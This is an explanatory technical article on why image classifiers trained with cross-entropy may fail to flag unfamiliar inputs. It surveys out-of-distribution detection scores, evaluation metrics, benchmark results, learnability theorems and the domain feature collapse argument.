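# Why a trained classifier may not reveal that an input is unfamiliar: training objectives and out-of-distribution detection

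## Classifiers, detectors and how detection is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs will label a photograph of an airplane "cat" or "dog", because it has no other possible output. It may even give that label a high probability. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the airplane only needs to have some of the features that separate cats from dogs for this to happen, even if it looks little like either animal.

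Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying inputs that come from outside the distribution of a classifier's training data. A detector adds a signal to the classifier's answer that flags these inputs. A driving system can then hand control back to the driver, or a diagnostic system can pass a scan to a doctor, instead of acting on a meaningless label.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

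An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from any other. Taken literally, this means almost any change makes an input OOD, such as a new camera, a different hospital or snow. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark suite for detectors, proposes a stricter definition, in which an OOD distribution puts nearly all of its probability in regions where the training distribution has practically none. These distributions are over pairs of an input and its label, so a picture of a car is OOD for an animal classifier, whose training data contains no pictures labelled "car".

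Two kinds of distribution shift matter here. A semantic shift introduces classes absent from training. A covariate shift changes the appearance or source of the inputs but not their correct labels. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives an example of each. A bicycle is a semantic shift for a system that never learned that category. Nightfall is a covariate shift, which adds no new categories but may well make the system worse at recognising the ones it learned.

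Whether a detector should flag the night-time picture depends on what the system is for. Zhang and colleagues count covariate-shifted pictures of known classes as ID, on the grounds that a blurry dog is still a dog. This stretches the meaning of "distribution", but it suits a classifier that is meant to work in bad light. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) mentions medical imaging as an exception, because a cautious designer may want to reject any image that departs from the training data at all. Most researchers mean semantic shift when they write "OOD", and most experiments test for it.

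Researchers also sort OOD inputs into near OOD, which closely resemble the training data, and far OOD, which plainly do not. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, the usual near-OOD sets contain other objects, such as bottles and apples, photographed in much the same way. The far-OOD sets contain digits, textures and scenery. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, defined near OOD as having only a semantic shift and far OOD as also having an obvious change of style. This distinction works less well for ImageNet, because the 1,000 classes in its standard version cover so much that it is hard to say what is far from them. Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped the ImageNet test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. A finding that near OOD is harder on ImageNet is thus partly a result of how the test sets were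 grouped.

### From picture to logits

It helps to cut a classifier network in two just before its last layer. Everything up to the cut is the encoder. It turns a picture $x$ into a vector of features $h(x)$, the representation, which has 512 numbers in the small ResNet-18 networks common in this research. The last layer holds a weight vector $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$ for each class $k$, and computes one score per class:

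$$f_k(x) = w_k^\top h(x) + b_k$$

These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The denominator sums over the known classes only, so their probabilities always add up to one, and no probability is left for the possibility that the input belongs to none of them.

Training adjusts the encoder and the last layer together to reduce the cross-entropy loss. For a picture with correct label $y$ the loss is

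$$L = -\log p(y \mid x) = -f_y(x) + \log \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$$

The loss falls as the probability of the correct class rises. It is about 0.02 when that probability is 0.976 and about 0.70 when it is 0.498. The derivatives of the loss push the correct logit up in proportion to the probability not yet assigned to the correct class, and push each other logit down in proportion to the probability of its class. Both effects fade as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. The loss depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the loss.

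### Five detection scores

A detector computes a detection score $s(x)$ for each input and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$. By the more common convention, a higher score means a more familiar input, so the detector accepts the input if $s(x) \ge \lambda$ and flags it otherwise. The operator can set $\lambda$ from ID data alone, typically so that the detector accepts 95% of it. A post-hoc detector computes its score from an already trained classifier. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) gives the practical reasons to prefer post-hoc detectors: they require no retraining, they don't affect the classifier's accuracy, and they need no examples of the unknown inputs in advance.

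The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of whichever class comes out on top:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p(k \mid x)$$

The maximum logit skips the softmax:

$$s_{\text{max}}(x) = \max_k f_k(x)$$

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed using the maximum logit because maximum softmax probability (MSP) performed poorly on datasets with hundreds of classes. In these datasets, an ordinary image can get a low top probability because several similar classes divide the probability between them.

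The energy score uses all the logits at once, by way of the same log-sum-exp that appears in the loss:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) define energy as the negative of this log-sum-exp, following a convention from physics, so low energy indicates a familiar input. They argue that the log-sum-exp should be high on ID data because cross-entropy training raises the correct logit on training pictures, and the largest logit dominates the log-sum-exp.

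Two further scores work on the representation and ignore the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean $\mu_c$ of the training features for each class $c$, plus one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how features spread around their class means. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean:

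$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c \, (h(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ rescales each direction by how much the training features vary along it. Suppose the variance is 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another. A point 2 units from the mean gets an unremarkable score of $-2^2/4 = -1$ if it lies along the first direction, but $-2^2/0.25 = -16$ if it lies along the second.

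This treats each class as a bell-shaped cloud, with the same shape for every class. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on real features and found that the clouds are not bell-shaped. They dropped the assumption. Their score rescales each feature vector to length one, $z = h(x)/\lVert h(x) \rVert$, and measures how far it lies from the $k$-th closest training vector $z_{(k)}$:

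$$s_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

For CIFAR-10 they used $k = 50$.

These scores can rank the same two inputs in opposite orders. Suppose a three-class classifier gives one picture logits of (5, 1, 0) and another (5, 5, 0). The first picture has an MSP of 0.976 and a log-sum-exp of 5.02, while the second has an MSP of 0.498 and a log-sum-exp of 5.70. The second picture is much more unfamiliar according to MSP, but the first is more unfamiliar according to energy. The two tie on maximum logit, which is 5 for both.

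Where the disagreement comes from is easy to see once the logarithm of MSP is written out:

$$\log s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k f_k(x) - \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

The second term is the energy score with a minus sign. A second strong class raises the log-sum-exp, which makes the picture look more familiar by the energy score but also lowers its MSP. A dog that could be either of two similar breeds might produce logits like (5, 5, 0) without being unfamiliar.

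The opposite also happens. Liu and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 picture and a house-number photograph that receive almost the same MSP from one CIFAR-10 network, 1.0 and 0.99, but have log-sum-exps of 11.19 and 7.11. The softmax keeps only the differences between logits, so it discards the overall level that separated these two pictures.

### Measuring a detector

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector because it depends on the threshold, and because a detector that accepts every input scores high accuracy when OOD inputs are rare. Researchers mostly report two other metrics.

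AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random ID input is scored as more familiar than a random OOD input. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. FPR@95 (the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate) is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

Suppose a detector scores 20 ID pictures and 5 OOD pictures. One ID picture scores 0.40, one scores 0.60, twelve score between 0.80 and 0.94, and six score above 0.95. The OOD pictures score 0.30, 0.50, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.95. Taking the OOD pictures in that order, the ID picture scores higher in 20 + 19 + 19 + 18 + 6 = 82 of the 100 possible ID–OOD pairs, so the AUROC is 0.82. The highest threshold that accepts 19 of the 20 ID pictures is 0.60. Two of the five OOD pictures score above it, so FPR@95 is 40%.

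If the OOD pictures at 0.50 and 0.55 moved up to 0.65, the AUROC would barely change, from 0.82 to 0.80, but FPR@95 would double to 80%. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, whereas FPR@95 depends on the scores near those of the least familiar-looking ID inputs, so a detector can score fairly well on one measure and be close to useless by the other.

Published FPR@95 figures are not always comparable, because some researchers, including Zhang and colleagues, treat OOD as the positive class. Their FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs. AUROC is the same whichever class is treated as positive.

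The other problem arises when OOD inputs are rare. *What Information Matters?* (2026), a paper on detection in graph data, warns that AUROC can then look too good. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs raises about 50 false alarms for every OOD input it detects, even if the detector misses none.

OOD test sets also need to be checked for images of the training classes. If cats are a training class and the OOD set contains a few, a detector is penalised for correctly accepting them. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from one of their CIFAR-10 test sets because the images overlapped with CIFAR classes.

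### The 2016 baseline and its successors

The field's usual starting point is *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which proposed maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a baseline, built test tasks from existing datasets and introduced AUROC as a measure. Bendale and Boult had already tried thresholding the softmax in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015). They found that it helped only somewhat, and objected that it rejects uncertain predictions rather than unknown classes.

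Hendrycks and Gimpel found that MSP nevertheless worked rather well. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and photographs of scenes as OOD data, it reached an AUROC of 0.95. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%, yet MSP still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90. This was possible because real digits generally scored even higher, and AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The top probability was therefore useful for ranking inputs, even though it was not a reliable measure of confidence. MSP was much weaker when the new inputs were similar to the training data. For a network that tags parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC was 0.80 on tweets and only 0.61 on blog posts, which read more like news.

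Most later methods kept the arrangement and changed the formula. Zhang and colleagues ran all five scores on the same networks, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and the larger ResNet-50 for ImageNet, with these AUROCs:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near OOD | CIFAR-10, far OOD | ImageNet, near OOD | ImageNet, far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Maximum logit | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
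| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

On near OOD for ImageNet, none of the four successors improves on MSP by even one percentage point, and Mahalanobis distance is not far above chance. Nearest-neighbour distance leads on CIFAR-10 but falls behind on near OOD for ImageNet.

Averages over several test sets also hide how much a detector's performance varies between them. On one CIFAR-10 network, Sun and colleagues measured an FPR@95 of 9% for Mahalanobis distance and 60% for MSP when the OOD inputs were house numbers. When the OOD inputs were scenery, Mahalanobis distance did worse than MSP, at 84% against 62%.

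Near-OOD detection is still hard in 2026. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 pictures from ImageNet's validation set that carry an ImageNet label but show something outside its 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb (an aquarium fish) labelled "electric ray". Because these pictures went through the same collection process as the rest of ImageNet, a detector cannot exploit a difference in style or source. Across eight classifiers and 21 post-hoc detectors, the best pairing had an FPR@95 of 64.4%.

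Like MSP, all of those detectors compute their scores from a network trained to tell known classes apart. Li and colleagues argue that such scores don't measure whether an input is unfamiliar.

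## What each objective asks for

Researchers have used "unfamiliar" to describe at least four kinds of input, and a detector that finds one kind perfectly can be poor at finding another.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, give a picture on which the four come apart. They brightened CIFAR-10 test pictures in steps and ran a ResNet-34 classifier on them. Its accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 38% at the strongest setting, but one cat came out as "cat" every time. At the strongest setting, a detector should treat that cat as follows:

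| Target | Flag the input if | The brightened cat |
|---|---|---|
| Another distribution | it came from a source other than the training distribution | Flag |
| Unseen class | its correct label is not on the classifier's list | Accept |
| Low density | the training distribution rarely produces inputs like it | Flag |
| Error | the classifier gives it a wrong label | Accept |

The reverse case is an ordinary test picture of a frog that the same network labelled "ship". An error detector should flag it, even though it shows a known class and comes from the training distribution.

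The boundary of the first target is also not clearly defined. When the brightness factor is 2, accuracy is about 13 percentage points lower than on the original pictures, but the classifier still classifies over 80% of them correctly. Guérin and colleagues see no simple way to decide whether the brightened pictures count as OOD.

### The best test between two known distributions

Suppose a designer knows both the ID distribution and the OOD distribution. The best possible test then uses the likelihood ratio, which says how much more probable an input is under one than under the other:

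$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})}$$

The test flags $x$ when $\Lambda(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-alarm rate on ID inputs catches more OOD inputs.

To prove this, let $R$ be the set of inputs that the ratio test flags, and $R'$ the set that another test flags with the same false alarm rate. Because the false alarm rates are equal, removing the inputs that both tests flag leaves the same ID probability, $m$, in each set. Every input left in $R$ has a ratio above $t$, so their total OOD probability is at least $tm$. Every input left in $R'$ has a ratio of $t$ or less, so their total OOD probability is at most $tm$. The other test therefore flags no larger a share of OOD inputs than the ratio test does.

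Since this holds at every false alarm rate, the ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC, as Zhang and Wischik (2022) point out in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*. They reach the same score through Bayes' rule. If a fraction $\pi$ of all inputs are OOD, then

$$p(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{\pi \Lambda(x)}{\pi \Lambda(x) + 1 - \pi}$$

This rises with $\Lambda(x)$, so both quantities rank inputs identically. The rate $\pi$ affects only where to put the threshold. An input with a ratio of 9 has a 50% chance of being OOD if one input in ten is OOD, but only about 0.9% if one in a thousand is.

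*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) shows that a low-density detector, which ranks inputs by $p(x \mid \text{ID})$, is equivalent to the ratio test with uniform noise as the OOD distribution. Uniform noise is a strange assumption about what a deployed camera will see, and a detector that relies on it can fail badly. Zhang and Wischik give an example in which ID values follow a bell curve centered on 0 with standard deviation 1, and OOD values follow a much narrower bell curve also centered on 0. If the narrow curve has a standard deviation of 0.1, the ratio of OOD to ID density is 10 at $x = 0$ and practically zero at $x = 1$. The best test therefore flags values near 0, where ID density is highest. A low-density detector flags values far from 0 instead and has an AUROC of 0.06.

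A rare input can also be safe to treat as ID. Li and colleagues give an example where both curves have standard deviation 1, with the ID curve centred on 0 and the OOD curve on 2. The ratio of OOD to ID density is then $e^{2x-2}$. A value of $-3$ is very rare under the ID curve, but it is still about 3,000 times more likely there than under the OOD curve.

### What cross-entropy determines

A classifier's training loss contains neither half of this ratio as something to learn. Averaged over the training distribution, the cross-entropy loss is

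$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x \mid \text{ID})} \left[ -\sum_y p(y \mid x) \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the true frequency of label $y$ for input $x$ and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the classifier's probability. For each input, the sum in brackets is smallest when the two agree. The density $p(x \mid \text{ID})$ only sets how much each input counts towards the average. It has no effect on which output is ideal for an input, as long as the density there is above zero.

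Suppose 98% of a cat–dog classifier's training pictures show an animal indoors, 2% show one in snow, and none show airplanes. If every label is unambiguous, the loss is lowest when the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 1 in both settings, so the ideal output does not reflect that indoor pictures are 49 times more common. Airplanes are not included in the average, so every possible output for them gives the same loss and none is ideal. The formula also does not include $p(x \mid \text{OOD})$.

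The logits have even more freedom than the probabilities, because the loss ignores any amount added equally to all of them. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) notes that this amount, $c(x)$, can be different for each input. The energy score moves with it:

$$\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x) + c(x)} = c(x) + \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

Adding a suitable $c(x)$ to every logit could give a classifier any energy scores without changing its predictions or loss. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) proposes using this freedom to represent a density over inputs. Cross-entropy alone does not determine that density. When energy does separate ID from OOD inputs in an ordinary classifier, the separation comes from how the network reached a low loss, since the loss itself doesn't require it.

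One can also work backwards from a score to the OOD distribution for which it would be ideal. Zhang and Wischik do this for entropy, a measure of how evenly a classifier spreads its probability over the classes, and a close relative of MSP. Flagging high entropy $H(x)$ is the best test if

$$p(x \mid \text{OOD}) \propto e^{H(x)} \, p(x \mid \text{ID})$$

With $K$ classes, $e^{H(x)}$ lies between 1 and $K$, so the formula describes a source that produces only pictures the training distribution could also produce, but over-represents the ambiguous ones. For the cat–dog classifier, this source would produce more animals that could be either a cat or a dog, but no airplanes.

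This analysis applies to a model flexible enough to reach the minimum of the loss. A real network uses the same weights for cats and airplanes, so its response to an airplane is a by-product of what it learned about cats and dogs. That response could still track the likelihood ratio fairly well, which is consistent with the algebra.

### The thesis of Li and colleagues

The argument of Li and colleagues builds on this mismatch. It has five steps:

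1. Detection is about whether an input came from a different distribution, so a principled score should estimate $p(\text{OOD} \mid x)$.
2. Training on ID labels rewards features that separate the known classes from each other. A network that only ever had to tell trucks from cars has no reason to learn what distinguishes a dog from both.
3. A score on the representation measures how far an input's features are from the training features. It fails when OOD and ID features coincide. When they differ, the designer still has to know which directions to weigh most, and that depends on the OOD data.
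4. A score on the logits measures label uncertainty. Some ID inputs are ambiguous, and a classifier can be sure of its label for an OOD input.
5. Mixing the two kinds of score, or using a larger network, leaves the mismatch in place.

They conclude that detecting OOD inputs with supervised models trained on ID data is "a wholly misspecified enterprise, with no easy fix".

The five steps show that training on ID labels does not guarantee that any score will rank inputs as the likelihood ratio would. They do not establish the stronger claim that training leaves no useful signal at all, mainly because a network may learn something it had no particular reason to learn. For example, edges and textures that help to separate trucks from cars may look quite different on a dog. A score that measures something other than $p(\text{OOD} \mid x)$ can still help detect OOD inputs if the two tend to go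 together, just as doctors use temperature to look for infection.

The benchmark results also count against the strong reading. On CIFAR-10, Zhang, Yang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.91 for MSP on far OOD, which would be impossible without a useful signal. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these methods sometimes achieve reasonable results and that pretraining on many classes generally helps. Their experiments with oracle detectors support an intermediate claim, that for particular networks and OOD sets some error remains no matter which score one computes from the features.

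*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) agrees that detectors without OOD examples perform worse than an oracle, but it attributes one failure, an AUROC of 0.326, to an error in the benchmark. The OOD set included a class the model had been trained on. Correcting this raised the AUROC to 0.911.

### Whether detection itself is the problem

Some of the difficulty applies to any OOD detector, whether or not it uses a classifier. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove that no detector, even one built with perfect knowledge of the ID distribution, can beat chance against every OOD distribution. Their proof relies on a detection score reducing an entire image to one number, so that many different images share a score.

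For example, suppose the training distribution produces pictures A, B, C and D equally often, and the score is 0.9 for A and B and 0.6 for C and D. Another source produces only A and C, each half of the time. Its distribution is different, but half its pictures score 0.9 and half score 0.6, as in training. Any threshold therefore flags the same share of pictures from each source, and the AUROC is 0.5. A score that separated A from B could detect this source but would miss some other one. The theorem requires only that inputs with the same score are not all identical, which is hard to avoid with images.

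The source in this example reshuffles familiar pictures, which is not what people usually worry about with OOD inputs. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath note that if ID and OOD inputs never coincide, the exact ID density separates them perfectly, since it is zero for every OOD input. But nobody has the exact density, only a finite sample of training data.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends their 2022 conference paper, examines what can be learned from a finite sample. Detection is learnable, in the paper's sense, for a collection of pairs of ID and OOD distributions if one algorithm, trained only on ID data, approaches the best achievable performance on every pair as the sample grows, at a rate that holds for all of them. Detection is not learnable if the collection contains every possible pair, because in some pairs the distributions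 overlap. When both distributions can produce the same input, the right decision depends on how common OOD inputs are, which cannot be learned from ID data.

Forbidding overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough either. Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result for families of detectors that have a finite VC dimension and can accept infinitely many inputs as familiar. The VC dimension measures a family's flexibility as the size of the largest set of inputs it can divide up in every possible way. Common neural networks have a finite VC dimension, which normally guarantees success in ordinary supervised learning but does not do so here.

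Fang and colleagues also find conditions under which detection is learnable. When there are finitely many possible ID distributions and inputs are confined to a bounded region, detection is learnable exactly when a "compatibility" condition holds. For each ID distribution, a single detector must come arbitrarily close to the best result both on the ID data and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it. They conclude that we should not expect a universal detector, though their theory covers images whose classes and style both differ clearly from the training data.

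Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition by letting the necessary sample size vary from one ID–OOD pair to another. Detection is then learnable if every OOD input lies more than some fixed distance $\tau$ from the ID distribution. Non-overlap alone is still not enough, because infinitely many ID–OOD pairs fit any finite sample. Their algorithm accepts an input only if no permitted OOD source could have produced it. With a gap of $\tau$, this amounts to accepting everything within $\tau$ of a training example, which is nearest-neighbour detection with $k = 1$. As the sample grows, the accepted region expands to cover nearly all of the ID distribution. Non-overlapping distributions are also learnable if the ID or the OOD density is smooth enough.

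Garov and Chaudhuri's theorems don't involve class labels, so any detector trained only on ID data needs an assumption about OOD data. This includes density models, which Li and colleagues criticise for the same reason. They also point out that which feature directions are useful depends on the OOD data. ID data lacks that information, so a better training objective could only lead to a better guess.

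The point about what a classifier has reason to learn is specific to classifiers, and the gap condition helps show why it matters. The gap has to exist in the space where the detector measures distance. In pixel space a dog is never identical to a truck, but the number of examples needed to cover the ID distribution grows exponentially with the dimension, so practical detectors measure distance in a representation. If the encoder maps dogs onto the same features as some training class, the gap disappears there, and detection becomes impossible from the features even though it may have been possible from the pictures. Li and colleagues make the same point when they deny that OOD detection is "fundamentally difficult" and note that a dog should be easy to tell from trucks and cars.

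### Detecting failures instead

Guérin and colleagues argue that safety-critical systems should detect the classifier's wrong answers rather than distribution shift, which is only a proxy for them. They define a classifier's scope as the set of inputs it labels correctly, and call the task of flagging all other inputs out-of-model-scope detection. Unlike OOD detection, this task depends on the particular network, because a better classifier has a larger scope and so fewer inputs to flag.

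Researchers tested how well out-of-distribution (OOD) detection works as a proxy for catching a classifier's errors. They simulated a perfect detector, which flags every OOD input and accepts every in-distribution (ID) input, and counted the errors it caught. They used two networks and 27 OOD sets built around CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a house-number dataset. When the OOD inputs were unseen classes, the median share of errors caught was below 93%, and the missed errors were misclassified ID images. Results were worse under covariate shifts, where the detector also rejected many inputs that the networks had classified correctly.

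The figure of 93% depends heavily on the mix of inputs. A classifier with 94% accuracy makes 600 mistakes on 10,000 ID pictures. If we add 10,000 pictures of unseen classes, a perfect OOD detector misses 600 of 10,600 errors, or about 6%. If we add only 100, it misses 600 of 700, or about 86%. The rarer OOD inputs are in practice, the larger the share of errors that are ordinary mistakes on ID inputs.

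Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, make a similar case with the example of a classifier that separates apes from bears and receives a picture of an ape of a breed absent from its training data. People can disagree about whether the picture is an outlier, but anyone with the correct label can check whether the classifier got it right. They therefore measure the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all thresholds (lower is better), on ordinary test data, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes and new classes.

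None of the published methods tested beat softmax baselines such as maximum softmax probability (MSP) across this range. With a vision transformer on wildlife photographs from the training distribution, the average error rate was 0.086 for MSP and 0.188 for Mahalanobis distance. When a house-number classifier received CIFAR-10 pictures, Mahalanobis distance had the lower rate, 0.049 compared with 0.053 for MSP.

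MSP detects errors on known classes well because of the training objective. If a classifier has learned $p(y \mid x)$ correctly, the probability that its answer is wrong is one minus the MSP. Cross-entropy training therefore teaches the classifier to estimate its own probability of error, as long as the inputs resemble the training data.

One objection to this change of target is that the classifier can be right by luck. The brightened cat is within the classifier's scope as Guérin and colleagues define it, so a perfect failure detector would accept it. But the classifier mislabels 62% of pictures at that brightness, and the correct labels aren't available at run time. Unless the detector has evidence that distinguishes this cat from the mislabeled pictures, accepting the cat means accepting the mistakes too. Guérin and colleagues consider a definition that would avoid this problem, under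 which a set of images is OOD if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. They point out that this definition can't determine whether a single image is OOD.

Recent work on aircraft landing systems has focused more on whether a model is reliable than on whether a single answer is correct. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a model's scope as the inputs on which it is acceptably accurate or "safe", regardless of how close they are to the training data. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) examines the network for the features its final stage relies on. If those features are absent, the system should discard the prediction, even when the image looks valid and the output is confident, which means it would also discard answers that are correct by luck.

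When an input belongs to an unseen class, every label the classifier can give is wrong, so a detector of errors and a detector of unseen classes should both flag it. The guarantee that MSP tracks the chance of error doesn't cover such inputs, so a post-hoc detector has to rely on whatever differences between the new class and the old ones remain in the encoder's features.

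## What training on labels removes from the representation

A classifier with only two inputs is enough to show how training can erase a difference. Each example is a pair $(x_1, x_2)$. The class depends on $x_1$ alone, and $x_2$ is 0 in every training example. If the examples were X-rays, $x_2$ might measure how much colour the image contains. The encoder computes a single feature,

$$h(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

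and the last layer turns it into class probabilities. Training changes each weight in proportion to the derivative of the loss, which for $w_2$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} \, x_2 = 0$$

The data therefore never changes $w_2$, but weight decay, a standard addition to training, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay rate of 0.0005, a weight that starts at 0.5 falls to 0.0034 after 100,000 steps and keeps falling towards zero. When $w_2$ reaches zero, (2, 50) and (2, 0) have the same feature, $2w_1$, so nothing computed from the encoder's output can distinguish them.

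Without weight decay, $w_2$ keeps its random starting value, and $x_2$ affects the feature only because of that value. Suppose $w_1$ ends training at 1.5, so that (2, 0) has the feature 3. If $w_2$ started at 0.1, then (2, 50) has the feature 8, which may well be larger than anything in the training data. If $w_2$ started at −0.04, then (2, 50) has the feature 1 and looks like an ordinary input with $x_1$ of about 0.67.

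### A limit on every score

Total variation distance is a general measure of this damage. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

A detector that works from the features accepts an input when $h(x)$ falls in some set $A$. The share of ID inputs it accepts (its true-positive rate) minus the share of OOD inputs it accepts (its false-positive rate) is

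$$P_{\text{ID}}(h \in A) - P_{\text{OOD}}(h \in A) \le \text{TV}(h_{\text{ID}}, h_{\text{OOD}}) \le \text{TV}(x_{\text{ID}}, x_{\text{OOD}})$$

The first inequality holds by definition. The second holds because each set of features corresponds to the set of inputs that the encoder maps into it, so comparing the distributions on sets of features checks only some of the sets of inputs. The encoder therefore cannot create a difference between two sources, though it can remove one.

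For any score computed from the features, FPR@95 is at least 0.95 minus the total variation distance between the in-distribution and OOD feature distributions. If that distance is 0.6, a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs also accepts at least 35% of OOD inputs.

Suppose the OOD inputs in the two-input example have the usual values of $x_1$ but an $x_2$ of 50. They never overlap with the training inputs, so the distance between the two input distributions is 1. With $w_2 = 0$, the distance between the feature distributions is 0, and every score computed from the features has an AUROC of 0.5. Even a detector trained on labelled features from both sources would do no better. With $w_2 = 0.0034$, the OOD features shift by 0.17. If the features of each class follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the distance between the feature distributions is at most 0.07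 and FPR@95 is at least 88%.

### The domain feature collapse theorem

In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue that something similar happens whenever the training data comes from a single domain, such as X-rays or satellite pictures. Domain features are those that distinguish an X-ray, for example, from other kinds of image. If every training image is an X-ray, these features don't help the classifier tell one disease from another.

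The argument uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy $H(a)$ is the uncertainty about $a$, in bits, and the mutual information $I(a; b)$ is how much of that uncertainty disappears for someone who learns $b$. A representation $z$ is sufficient for the label $y$ if

$$I(x; y \mid z) = 0$$

which means that the picture $x$ adds nothing about the label for someone who already has $z$. A copy of the whole picture is sufficient. A sufficient representation is minimal if one can compute it from every other sufficient representation, so it contains nothing that any of the others could do without.

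Tishby and co-authors introduced the information bottleneck in 1999 as a generalisation of this idea that, as *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement* (2017) puts it, allows a trade-off between fidelity and complexity. The loss is

$$L_{\text{IB}} = I(x; z) - \beta \, I(z; y)$$

The first term penalises information that $z$ retains about the picture, the second rewards information that it retains about the label, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. Suppose a set of X-rays shows two equally common diseases and comes from four equally common scanners, with no connection between disease and scanner. A representation that records both holds 3 bits, 1 for the disease and 2 for the scanner, so its loss is $3 - \beta$. Recording only the disease lowers the loss to $1 - \beta$.

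The theorem assumes that a picture consists of two independent parts, domain features $x_d$ and class features $x_y$, and that $x_y$ alone determines the label in training. Any sufficient representation that minimises $L_{\text{IB}}$ then satisfies $I(x_d; z) = 0$. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. The encoder always gives the same picture the same features, so $I(x; z)$ equals $H(z)$.
2. Every sufficient representation has the same $I(z; y)$, which equals $H(y)$. The second term of the loss is therefore the same for all of them, and the one with the smallest $H(z)$ wins.
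3. $H(z)$ cannot be smaller than $H(y)$, because $z$ has to determine the label. A representation that records the label and nothing else reaches this minimum.
4. At the minimum, $z$ is a function of the label. The label is a function of $x_y$, which is independent of $x_d$, so $z$ is independent of $x_d$ too.

Yang and colleagues reach the last step by a longer route, ruling out case by case the representations that depend on $x_d$.

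### What zero information leaves open

The theorem measures information under the training distribution, so its conclusion is weaker than it looks. In the two-input example, $x_2$ never varies during training, so it has zero mutual information with anything, including the output of an encoder that copies both inputs in full. Yet that encoder separates (2, 50) from (2, 0).

The same gap remains even if the domain features vary in training. Suppose $x_2$ is randomly 0 or 1 in training, and an encoder outputs the class when $x_2$ is at most 1 and a third value when it is larger. On the training data, this encoder outputs only the class, so it minimises the bottleneck loss and its output contains no information about $x_2$. It still detects every input with $x_2 = 50$, because it outputs the third value for all of them.

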